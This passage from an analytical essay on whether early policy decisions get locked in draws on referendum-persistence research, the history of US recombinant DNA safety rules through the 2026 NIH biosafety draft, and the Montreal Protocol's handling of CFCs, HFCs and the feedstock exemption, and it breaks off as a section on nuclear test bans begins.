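Failed policies can also return through bargaining. Freitas-Groff found that policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. Legislators who can't agree on a 5 percent tax may settle for 3 percent, whereas voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure. If passing any version of the policy counts as success, the effect of losing the first vote may disappear for taxes and acts of Congress. Otherwise, policies in Congress and foreign referendums persisted broadly as they did in the American states, though the samples were smaller and he could follow them for less time.

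### From ballot measures to technology rules

Rules for a contested technology should be less persistent than the average ballot measure. Campaigners, companies and journalists may watch the subject for decades, which removes the inattention that seems to protect most laws. The rules also contain many details to bargain over, such as exposure limits, exemptions and deadlines. In both respects they look more like taxes than like the typical state referendum.

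Close votes may also be unrepresentative. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), a paper on school-spending referendums, warns that an effect measured at the pass mark need not hold for lopsided votes, because places where a measure wins or loses decisively may differ from places where the vote is close. Freitas-Groff added a simulation to a later version of his paper to try to account for this. In the simulation, persistence after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support, which would reduce 40 points to about 30. Popular policies are more likely to pass eventually, so a single defeat makes less difference.

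Other differences make an early defeat worse. A state that adopts an income tax twenty years late gets much the same tax, but a government that restricts a chemical twenty years late must also deal with twenty years of emissions. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy was in force, not whether it could still do what its supporters had wanted. A law can stay in force long after the technology it governs has disappeared.

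The losing side may also find it harder to try again. Matsusaka (2025) collected 70 years of data on governments that changed their laws to hinder initiatives and referendums. An unprotected early decision can become harder to reverse if a legislature later removes the process that opponents would have used to challenge it.

Much technology policy takes the form of agency rules and treaties, which neither of the two referendum studies covers. The nearest comparison is with executive orders, which US presidents can issue and revoke on their own authority. Research has found that these are repealed at an even lower rate than Freitas-Groff found for referendums. But as he points out, a low repeal rate doesn't show whether another president would have issued the same order anyway. He also had too few policies of any one kind to tell whether pollution rules, for example, follow a different pattern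 from the rest. His 40 points are a reasonable starting guess for a new rule about which nothing else is known, but the rule's own history is a much better guide.

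## Recombinant DNA: safety rules that could be loosened

The American safety rules for recombinant DNA began with a pause that biologists imposed on themselves in 1974. By about 1982 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which wrote the rules, had greatly weakened them. But one early decision about what the rules should cover was still in effect in 2026.

Biologists of the early 1970s spliced genes from one organism into another using enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and leave ends that stick to other DNA cut the same way. They could cut up a frog's DNA and a bacterial plasmid, let the pieces join, and put the enlarged plasmid into *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the frog DNA along with its own, so a researcher could soon have billions of copies of a gene to study.

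Biologists used *E. coli* because they understood it better than almost any other organism. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces the worry about using it to 1972, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*. The group planned to put the result back into the bacterium, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. A year later, Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method that worked on DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited, then uneasy, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

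### Two things that might become permanent

The Academy set up a committee under Berg, and its eleven members published their advice as a letter to *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. New DNA put into *E. coli* "might possibly become widely disseminated among human, bacterial, plant, or animal populations".

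They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where the bacteria did not already have it. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They urged care with animal DNA in general, but did not ask for a pause. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they wanted the pause to last only until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading.

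That is a mild window claim, and it allowed for later revision. Others made stronger claims. Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in August 1976 that a single unnoticed accident could release a dangerous organism that nobody could ever eradicate. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, granted that nobody knew whether there was a hazard, but thought any hazard would be uniquely irreversible.

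Bacteria and the cells of higher organisms use different signals to switch genes on, and as far as anyone then knew, the two did not exchange genes in nature. Sinsheimer thought that if researchers put higher organisms' signals into bacteria, viruses that infect bacteria might pick them up and become able to infect animals and plants too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) summarised this view with Chargaff's contrast between aerosols and living things, but in more careful words. It said an escape "could not easily be undone", which allows that it might be undone with difficulty.

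Many of the same people also made a window claim about regulation, fearing they would get stuck with bad rules. FAS sorted molecular biologists into three schools: some thought the proposed guidelines too strict, some supported them, and some wanted much more caution. Members of all three worried that legislators or officials would turn the guidelines into rigid regulations that were hard to amend, and that contradictions in the regulations would multiply as research progressed, until the regulations collapsed in "quiet scientific revolt".

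### From a pause to a rulebook

Scientists everywhere kept to the seven-month moratorium, according to Grace, even though some disagreed with it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to replace it with graded safety rules but keep putting off the most worrying experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind about the danger, voted against the organisers' document. So did Stanley Cohen, another signer, and Joshua Lederberg.

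The NIH had already agreed to set up the body that Berg's committee had asked for, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. It met for the first time immediately after Asilomar and spent a year turning the conference's scheme into the NIH Guidelines, which came out in July 1976. They bound anyone who took NIH money. FAS described the two kinds of containment in the draft that spring, and the final version kept them. Physical containment had four levels:

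- **P1**: ordinary good laboratory practice.
- **P2**: limited access during experiments, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and precautions against releasing fine droplets.
- **P3**: air that flows inward, safety cabinets and gloves.
- **P4**: airlocks, clothing changes, showers, and decontamination of everything that leaves, as in a biological warfare laboratory.

Biological containment meant weakening the bacterium. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a K-12 strain so disabled that fewer than one cell in a hundred million should survive in the natural environment, and EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness animal tests had independently confirmed. Researchers could use a lower level of physical containment if they used a higher level of biological containment. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they needed either P4 with EK2 or P3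 with EK3. A few experiments were banned, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

P4 space was so scarce that requiring it for an experiment often meant postponing the work. By FAS's count, two-thirds of the country's total was at Fort Detrick, the army's former biological warfare centre in Maryland.

Asilomar was supposed to calm the public, but according to TIME's 1977 cover story *Doomsday*, it set off scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work and later extended it. The city appointed a board of residents, most of them with no training in the subject, to hear both sides. The board recommended letting the research go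 ahead with a few precautions beyond the NIH's, and in February 1977 the council made the recommendation law.

Kennedy's bill would have given an independent commission authority over recombinant DNA research, and Representative Paul Rogers led a rival effort in the House. By this time, signers of the 1974 letter were arguing that a special law would create a costly bureaucracy and add little safety. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977. House committees approved another bill in 1978, but neither chamber voted on such a bill.

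### What the bacteria turned out to do

In much of the early debate, people confused the K-12 strain with *E. coli* in general. Wild strains thrive in the gut, but K-12 had been grown in laboratory dishes for half a century after being taken from a patient in 1922. In 1975, British researchers had volunteers swallow it and found that it passed through them within days without colonizing the gut.

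In June 1977 specialists in gut infections reviewed the evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 does not establish itself in the human intestine. They also heard that deliberate attempts to make it a pathogen, by giving it genes that make related bacteria dangerous, had not produced a fully virulent strain. A random piece of frog DNA was therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident. The finding was narrower than its reputation, since it concerned the risk of an epidemic from one strain. It was less informative about other bacteria, or about the risk to a laboratory worker who swallows a strain that makes a toxin.

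Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH separately tested the fear about cancer viruses. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, and inserted its complete DNA into K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then checked their blood for polyoma antibodies, which would reveal even a slight infection. They reported in 1979 that mice given bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The purified recombinant DNA did not infect mice either, unless the researchers first cut the viral part free.

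The exception was DNA that held two copies of the virus's genome end to end, from which a mouse cell can recover one whole copy. Some of this material infected mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. Most biologists took the experiment to mean that putting a virus's DNA into K-12 makes it much less dangerous. Some critics replied that the double copies had opened a new, though weak, route of infection. Both readings fit the data, but mice are a likelier source of polyoma infection than K-12.

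Martin and Rowe had to do this work in P4, under the rules whose assumptions they were testing. A local resident sued to stop it. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The NIH got around this by running the risky experiment once, in its safest building.

Ordinary research also provided reassurance. FAS had noted in 1976 that bacteria copied genes from higher organisms but had not yet produced anything from them. One reason, which biologists discovered in 1977, is that many of these genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out. By 1978 scientists had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations with no sign of harm to anyone. That is weaker evidence than the feeding tests, because few laboratories were looking for harm and a cancer might take decades to appear.

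### Why loosening took until the 1980s

The rules did not change in 1977, though they could have if the specialists were largely reassured by the middle of that year. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee "struggled" for two and a half years to revise the 1976 Guidelines. He doubts that their initial strictness was the main problem. He points out that they contained no clear process for changing them, so a proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. He adds that an activist health secretary and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new agency may have slowed the revision further.

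The NIH issued its first big revision of the Guidelines in December 1978. It lowered many containment levels, exempted some experiments, and added the revision procedure the Guidelines had lacked. The NIH would now publish a proposed change, take comments, and hear the committee's advice in public before the director decided. The committee also gained more members from outside science. After another delay, the NIH moved most K-12 work to the lowest containment level in 1980. Some of the organisers of Asilomar now wanted to abolish the committee and make the Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman refused, but kept relaxing the rules. By about 1982 little oversight remained, and local committees did most of it.

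Walters puts the total delay to recombinant DNA research at two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, and he admired the committee he had served on, so his estimate may be too low. The growth of the industry suggests he isn't far off. Genentech started in 1976, the same year as the Guidelines, and had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. A few years later, a TIME cover story described gene-splicing companies "proliferating from coast to coast".

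The rules burdened some researchers more than others, however. Genentech's team built its insulin gene chemically, which was less restricted than copying one from human cells. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was working with natural DNA, had to take its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site. The issue also took up officials' time. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his working time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978, while running the rest of the NIH.

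### Mistaken, or only untested?

Chargaff's prediction that the spliced bacteria would outlive their makers was wrong for K-12, since the strain can't hold its own outside the laboratory. But nobody has tested his other claim, that an established organism is beyond recall, because none of these bacteria is known to have established itself. (Engineered crops, which farmers plant outdoors on purpose, are a different matter.)

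Laboratories have done vastly more recombinant DNA work since the early 1980s than before, mostly with little containment, and no epidemic has come of it. This is the best evidence that the precautions were not the reason the earlier work caused no disaster. The Soviet health ministry said in 1976 that it placed no limits on the research at any level, as FAS reported. No disaster is known to have followed there either, though Soviet secrecy makes that weak evidence.

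A good safety record can't show that a very rare catastrophe is unlikely enough. One biochemist quoted by FAS put the chance of a disease-causing hybrid at one in a hundred million, which he or she considered far too remote to justify strict rules. FAS disagreed, arguing that people already demanded that a reactor accident killing thousands be about a one-in-ten-million event each year, and that an epidemic might kill a thousand times as many. If public concern rises with the square of the death toll, as one specialist believed, the epidemic has to be about a million times less likely than the accident. By that standard, one in a hundred million is far too high, and forty uneventful years could not show that the true chance was any smaller.

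Walters thinks caution was prudent given what scientists knew in 1973 or 1975. That seems right for the moratorium, which halted some experiments for seven months and came with a promise that it would end. The Guidelines are harder to defend in full. Some of the reassuring arguments were available from the start. The microbiologist Bernard Davis, for example, reasoned that a bacterium burdened with foreign genes should lose out to its natural competitors. Grace notes that judging the risk took expertise in infectious disease and epidemiology, which the scientists at Asilomar probably lacked. The people who could have told them about K-12 met at Falmouth more than two years later. If they had met in 1975, the first Guidelines might have looked more like those of 1980.

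So Chargaff and Cavalieri's claim of a critical window was false for the organism that most of the argument was about. The claim still can't be tested for a more dangerous organism.

### The rule that outlasted the fear

In 1976 some molecular geneticists complained that they would face more safeguards for work with spliced DNA than their colleagues faced for comparable work with natural pathogens, which were known to make people ill. FAS printed the complaint before the Guidelines were final. In 1978 natural smallpox virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a photographer who worked in the building.

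The NIH kept the anomaly for half a century. Other American rules and advice came to cover natural pathogens, but the Guidelines still applied to work based on the technique it used. *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), an NIH presentation from February 2026, describes the current scope as "technique-based" and notes that risk doesn't depend only on technique. NIH director Bhattacharya gave much the same reason when he announced a replacement for the Guidelines on September 9, 2025, in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (2025). He wrote that some hazards lay outside the rules and that some routine recombinant work no longer needed the scrutiny.

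The agency published a draft on August 19, 2026. According to a comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026), the policy would extend to natural agents that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), but would drop genetically modified plants. Local committees could let one or a few members approve certain low-risk experiments, a practice the Guidelines forbid. Researchers would still need NIH approval the first time they wanted to lower containment for the most dangerous classes of agent.

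Comments closed on October 19. The NIH had planned to publish the final policy in the fall of 2026, but it appears not to have done so by early December. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy will take effect six months after publication, so the old Guidelines should remain in force until at least June 2027.

The scope of the NIH rules probably wasn't locked in, even though it lasted fifty years. The NIH could have changed it at any time, and once it decided to, it went from announcement to full draft in less than a year. There is little sign that anyone tried hard to change it before then and failed. Freitas-Groff's explanation for long-lived ballot measures, that hardly anyone is paying attention, fits better than lock-in. There was also more pressure to loosen the rules than to extend them, since in 1978 thousands of researchers wanted looser rules for their own experiments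 and few people stood to gain from extending the rules to someone else's.

The revision procedure may even have helped the old scope survive, because it made the rules easy to amend. NIH (2024) added requirements, about eight months after proposing them, for laboratory work on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Gene drives come much closer than K-12 did to what Chargaff feared, but the NIH could deal with them by amending the existing text, without asking whether it covered the right things.

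It probably helped that the rules were never a statute, since one agency head could approve a change that would otherwise have needed both houses of Congress. But the two and a half years of stalemate happened without a statute, and ended when the NIH adopted a procedure for changing the rules. Britain made it a legal duty in 1978 to notify the authorities of such experiments, and still relaxed its precautions at about the same time as the United States. Cambridge's ordinance was also a law, but it required laboratories to follow the NIH Guidelines, so most of its demands could loosen as the Guidelines did. In 1976 FAS had similarly suggested licensing researchers by law while leaving the safety instructions to officials who could change them overnight. Whether the details were written into the law or into rules that officials could change seems to have mattered most. The fear that Congress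 would freeze the field can't be tested, because no bill passed, but it applied to a law that spelled out the details itself.

Keeping the rules out of statute also limited enforcement, because the NIH could punish only the people it funded. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980. Companies such as Genentech submitted their plans voluntarily. The 2026 draft still relies on funding for enforcement. Biosafety Now, an advocacy group, has asked for the new policy to become law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). The NIH has asked the public how it might encourage laboratories outside its reach to comply voluntarily.

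## CFCs: a lasting pollutant and a treaty built to be tightened

Regulators could relax their overly strict rules on K-12 bacteria at little risk because the bacteria did not last outside the laboratory. CFCs do last, because they hardly react with anything. That made them safe in a kitchen refrigerator, but it also means that nothing near the ground destroys them and rain doesn't wash them out. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone that shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet light.

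At that height, ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The chlorine takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks and rains out.

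The worst ozone losses occur over Antarctica in spring. A ring of strong winds traps very cold air there, and clouds that form in this air speed up the destruction, according to an account of the 2026 ozone hole by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties.

### What ten more years would add

CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years. This means that about 1 percent of whatever remains disappears each year, so the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/100). Of one tonne released today, 61 percent will still be in the atmosphere in 50 years, 37 percent in 100 years and 14 percent in 200.

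Suppose factories release one tonne a year for ten more years and then stop. When they stop, 9.5 of the ten tonnes are still in the air. Fifty years after the factories stop, 5.8 tonnes remain, and after a hundred years 3.5 tonnes remain.

The effect on the date of recovery is larger than you would expect from those figures. If the factories had already been releasing a tonne a year for 30 years, about 26 tonnes would be in the air. Ten more years would raise that to 33 tonnes, which would take an extra 24 years to decay to any given lower level. The decay would also start ten years later, so a ten-year delay in stopping postpones recovery by 34 years.

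Delay postpones recovery further if emissions are growing. When they have long grown at a steady rate *g*, each year of delay postpones recovery by (1 + *g* × lifetime) years, or four years at 3 percent growth and a 100-year lifetime. The table compares CFC-12 with CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam, and with HFC-134a, a later substitute.

| Gas (approximate lifetime) | Left after 50 years | Ten-year delay, steady emissions | Ten-year delay, 3% growth |
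|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a (14 years) | 3% | 11 years | 14 years |
| CFC-11 (50 years) | 37% | 20 years | 25 years |
| CFC-12 (100 years) | 61% | 34 years | 40 years |

A partial cut does little because the 26 tonnes lose only about a quarter of a tonne a year. To stop the stock from growing, the factories would have to cut their emissions by about 74 percent. If they cut emissions by half, the stock would keep rising for centuries, towards 50 tonnes.

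### Thirteen years of argument

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, published the theory in *Nature* in 1974 and soon called for an end to CFCs in spray cans. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but they argued that waiting for it would be a mistake because the gas already in the air would go on doing damage for decades after the last can was sold. Their argument is a window claim about physical lock-in, but with no deadline after which action would be too late. Instead, each year of delay would make the damage greater and longer-lasting.

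DuPont, the largest manufacturer, replied that the theory was unproved and that the industry was paying for research that would test it within about three years. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The manufacturers said that waiting a few years would do little harm.

The estimates of the time gave some support to waiting. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions at the current rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. For a gas with a 100-year lifetime, three years of steady emissions add up to about 3 percent of the eventual stock. If losses are proportional to the stock, a three-year wait would therefore have destroyed about 0.2 percent of the ozone layer. The Academy thought it reasonable to put off regulation for up to two years while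 scientists took better measurements.

But the argument for a short wait is just as strong when the wait ends, so anyone who accepts it every three years will never act, and the losses will accumulate.

Nor did the research settle the matter. The Academy's estimate of the eventual loss moved like this:

- **1976**: about 7 percent
- **1979**: about 16.5 percent
- **1982**: 5 to 9 percent
- **1984**: 2 to 4 percent

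Assumed emissions had not changed enough to explain these swings. Chemists kept remeasuring how fast the reactions ran, and small changes in a few of these rates had large effects on the predicted ozone loss. Someone who followed the official figures would have been most alarmed in 1979 and fairly relaxed by 1984.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. This was the largest ozone loss anyone had seen, and no model had predicted it because the models left out reactions on cloud particles. The official estimate of ozone loss had been at its lowest just before the discovery.

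Waiting did not produce substitutes either. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, recalls that in the 1980s the alternatives either did not exist or seemed too expensive or unworkable. DuPont had worked on some after 1974 but wound the programme down around 1980, when American regulation no longer looked likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The options here depended on a credible threat to act, whereas the case for waiting assumes that people will know more and have better options later.

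### Half a cut, then a full one

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Spray cans accounted for about half of American use, and manufacturers could replace the propellant cheaply with hydrocarbons or a hand pump. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These measures did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had brought world production back to near its 1974 peak. Solving the easy part of the problem first had made the rest seem less urgent for a while.

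The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange, but did not require any reductions. The Montreal Protocol, which they adopted under the convention in September 1987, required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 20 percent below that level from 1993 and 50 percent below from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. The protocol only froze consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

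Calculations showed that a cut much larger than 50 percent was needed, even if every country complied. But the negotiators had agreed to the 50 percent cut before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Aircraft were flying through the hole that month to investigate the cause, and their measurements linked the ozone loss to chlorine. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, by roughly 2 to 3 percent since 1969. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, but within three weeks of his statement the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

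Governments replaced the 50 percent cut before it took effect. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries ended production by 2010.

The parties could move this fast partly because the Protocol contains two procedures for changing it. An **adjustment** changes the timetable for a substance the treaty already covers. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including any that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an **amendment**, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

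The London meeting used both procedures. It sped up the timetable for the original CFCs through an adjustment, which took effect in March 1991. It added controls on more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform through an amendment, which did not enter into force until August 1992. Copenhagen added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone destroyers that industry was using as stopgaps. All the amendments up to 1999 have 197 ratifications, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), so the slower procedure eventually worked too. The same report notes that the parties had never resorted to a vote. The threat of one may still have mattered, since a country that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out.

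The Protocol also requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years. Before each review, separate expert panels report to them on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and substitutes and their cost. The panels don't set the rules, but they make it hard for governments to avoid reconsidering them, and the reviews take place on schedule regardless of press attention. The first NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA had no such procedure, and revising them took two and a half confused years, whereas the Protocol had its first major revision 18 months after it entered into force.

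The revision procedure was only one reason the Protocol succeeded. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and those with substitutes to sell stood to gain from a ban that also applied to their competitors. The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. From 1991, the Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer countries, covered developing countries' extra costs. According to Birmpili, it had contributed more than $3.8 billion by 2018. Birmpili ran the Ozone Secretariat at the time and naturally stresses the treaty's design, but without substitutes, a treaty with the same clauses might well have stayed at a 50 percent cut.

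### Acting late and never acting

The best-known and most extreme estimate of what the treaty achieved comes from *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), which simulated a world where nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 percent a year. That world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

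In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. The air there had cooled enough to start the same kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. This is a serious problem for a wait-and-see approach, because decades of ozone measurements from the tropics would have shown no sign of the coming collapse.

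But the simulation assumes that governments never act and that production grows 3 percent a year from 1987, reaching about ten times its starting level by 2065. Even without action in 1987, governments probably would have stepped in long before then, as the ozone hole spread and people burned in the sun more quickly each summer. The nearer-term difference is also much smaller. Birmpili cites an estimate that the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013 without the Protocol.

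In *The Ozone Layer: The Road Not Taken* (1996), Michael Prather and colleagues supposed that nobody had recognised the danger in 1974, so CFC use kept growing and controls came later. This is a better test of the early warning's value because it allows for people recognising the danger eventually. Ozone losses in this scenario are deeper and last longer, but the gas still starts to decay once production stops, as it does in our world.

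If production grew by 3 percent a year, as Newman and colleagues assumed, the earlier arithmetic implies that a treaty ten years later would have postponed recovery by some 25 years for CFC-11 and 40 for CFC-12. In the early 1970s production was growing by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, each year of delay postpones recovery by 11 years for a gas with a 100-year lifetime. The 1974 warning may therefore have been most valuable for ending this rapid growth years before any treaty. Shoppers and spray-can makers were responsible for much of the change, and some of them acted before the American ban.

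The damage caused by the delay from 1974 to 1987 is harder to estimate. Scientists measure recovery against the chlorine level of 1980. If the world had stopped all emissions in the mid-1970s, chlorine would probably never have risen much above that level, leaving little to recover from. But most uses of CFCs had no substitute then, so a complete stop was not feasible. A realistic early policy would have banned CFCs in spray cans everywhere and started work on the other uses, which would have avoided part of the damage.

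The damage that did occur is proving as persistent as Molina and Rowland predicted. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way back to their earlier level since peaking around 2000. The WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong polar winds.

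Those dates come from the 2022 international assessment. The US ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA) has a page for the newer one, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which lists an executive summary, with the full report due by the end of 2026. The newer assessment is the better source for current dates.

The window was therefore partly real. CFCs were as hard to remove from the atmosphere as scientists had warned, and each year of delay added several years to the recovery. But governments never lost the ability to act. Those that missed their chance in 1974 could still act in 1987, and those that agreed only to halve CFCs in 1987 could still ban them in 1992. The delay meant decades of thinner ozone. In any of those years, it would have been false to claim that it was "now or never", but about right to warn that waiting would push recovery much further into the future.

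### The substitutes needed a treaty too

The treaty's phase-out of CFCs and HCFCs created a market for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which much of the industry adopted as replacements. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

This was not a blunder, because HFCs were an improvement on what they replaced. CFCs also warm the climate strongly, and Birmpili puts the net emissions avoided through ozone protection from 1990 to 2010 at more than 135 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. But demand for refrigeration and air conditioning kept growing, and the ozone treaty gave no one a reason to look for anything better than HFCs.

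Because HFCs were a new group of substances, the parties needed an amendment. They agreed one in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after six years of discussion and another of formal negotiation. Most industrialised countries must cut their HFC use by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 percent by 2045 or 2047, depending on their group. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. As of July 2026, 173 parties had ratified it, and it does not bind the other 25.

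This correction was slow compared with the move from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out of CFCs, and it will take another two decades to complete. But HFC-134a has an atmospheric lifetime of about 14 years, so only about 3 percent of what people release today will still be in the air in 50 years. An early choice of a short-lived substitute is therefore easier to reverse than a long-lived one, even when the politics are just as slow.

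HFC-23 is an exception, since it lasts for more than two centuries. It is mostly an unwanted by-product, and the Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. But the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports account for. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis. They failed to agree on how to set up more monitoring stations.

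### The exemption nobody went back to

The Protocol restricts substances that people will use in products and eventually release. It does not limit production for use as feedstock, an ingredient that factories turn into other chemicals. Feedstock does not harm the ozone layer unless some of it leaks.

*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, April 2026) checked the two assumptions behind this exemption against what later happened. The first was that only about 0.5 percent of the material would escape, a figure the treaty's technology panel gave in 1994 for well-managed plants. The second was that feedstock use would shrink. That seemed reasonable because a major use of carbon tetrachloride was to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out.

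Both assumptions proved wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, as factories made more HFCs, more of the gases that replace them, and more plastics such as Teflon and a polymer used in electric-car batteries. Leakage is now thought to be about 3.6 percent (2.5 percent during production, 0.5 percent in distribution and 0.6 percent when the factory converts the chemical), and 4.3 percent for carbon tetrachloride. With a leak rate about seven times the assumed one and a volume more than two and a half times that of 2000, emissions are roughly 19 times what the old assumption would have implied for 2000.

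After the ban on non-exempt uses of carbon tetrachloride was complete in 2010, atmospheric measurements still implied emissions of tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Known leaks, by-products and old landfills could not account for all of these emissions until researchers raised their estimate of the leak rate.

Reimann and colleagues projected three futures. With no feedstock emissions at all from 2024, chlorine in the mid-latitude stratosphere would return to its 1980 level in 2065. With leakage of 0.5 percent it would do so in 2066, so the exemption would have been nearly harmless had its first assumption held. At present leak rates the date is 2073, a delay of 7 years with a range of 6 to 11. (The WMO's earlier date of 2040 for most of the world refers to ozone itself, which other changes in the atmosphere also affect.)

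The projection assumes that demand for most feedstocks will stop growing after 2034, which is a guess. If demand for all feedstocks instead kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. The delay would also be about four years longer if the leak rate for one halon is 26 percent. Some data suggest that rate, but Reimann and colleagues did not find the evidence conclusive.

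The Secretariat says that the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but that figure doesn't count any of this, because the treaty's definition of production excludes feedstock. Chemical companies have built an industry on the exemption. Carbon tetrachloride accounts for the largest part of the projected harm, and demand for it is growing mainly because it is used to make the replacements for HFCs. The Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, is therefore adding to the leakage.

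So far, this looks more like neglect than lock-in. Removing the exemption would probably take another amendment, because it is part of the treaty's definition of production, but governments don't need an amendment to order their own factories to leak less. The parties have urged one another to do so since 1990. They returned to the subject in 2024 and postponed a decision in November 2025.

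## Nuclear test bans: what the partial treaty of 1963 closed off

The Montreal Protocol began as a partial deal, and governments tightened it within three years. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was also partial, banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground. Governments took another 33 years to agree on a ban on all nuclear explosions, and that ban is still not in force.

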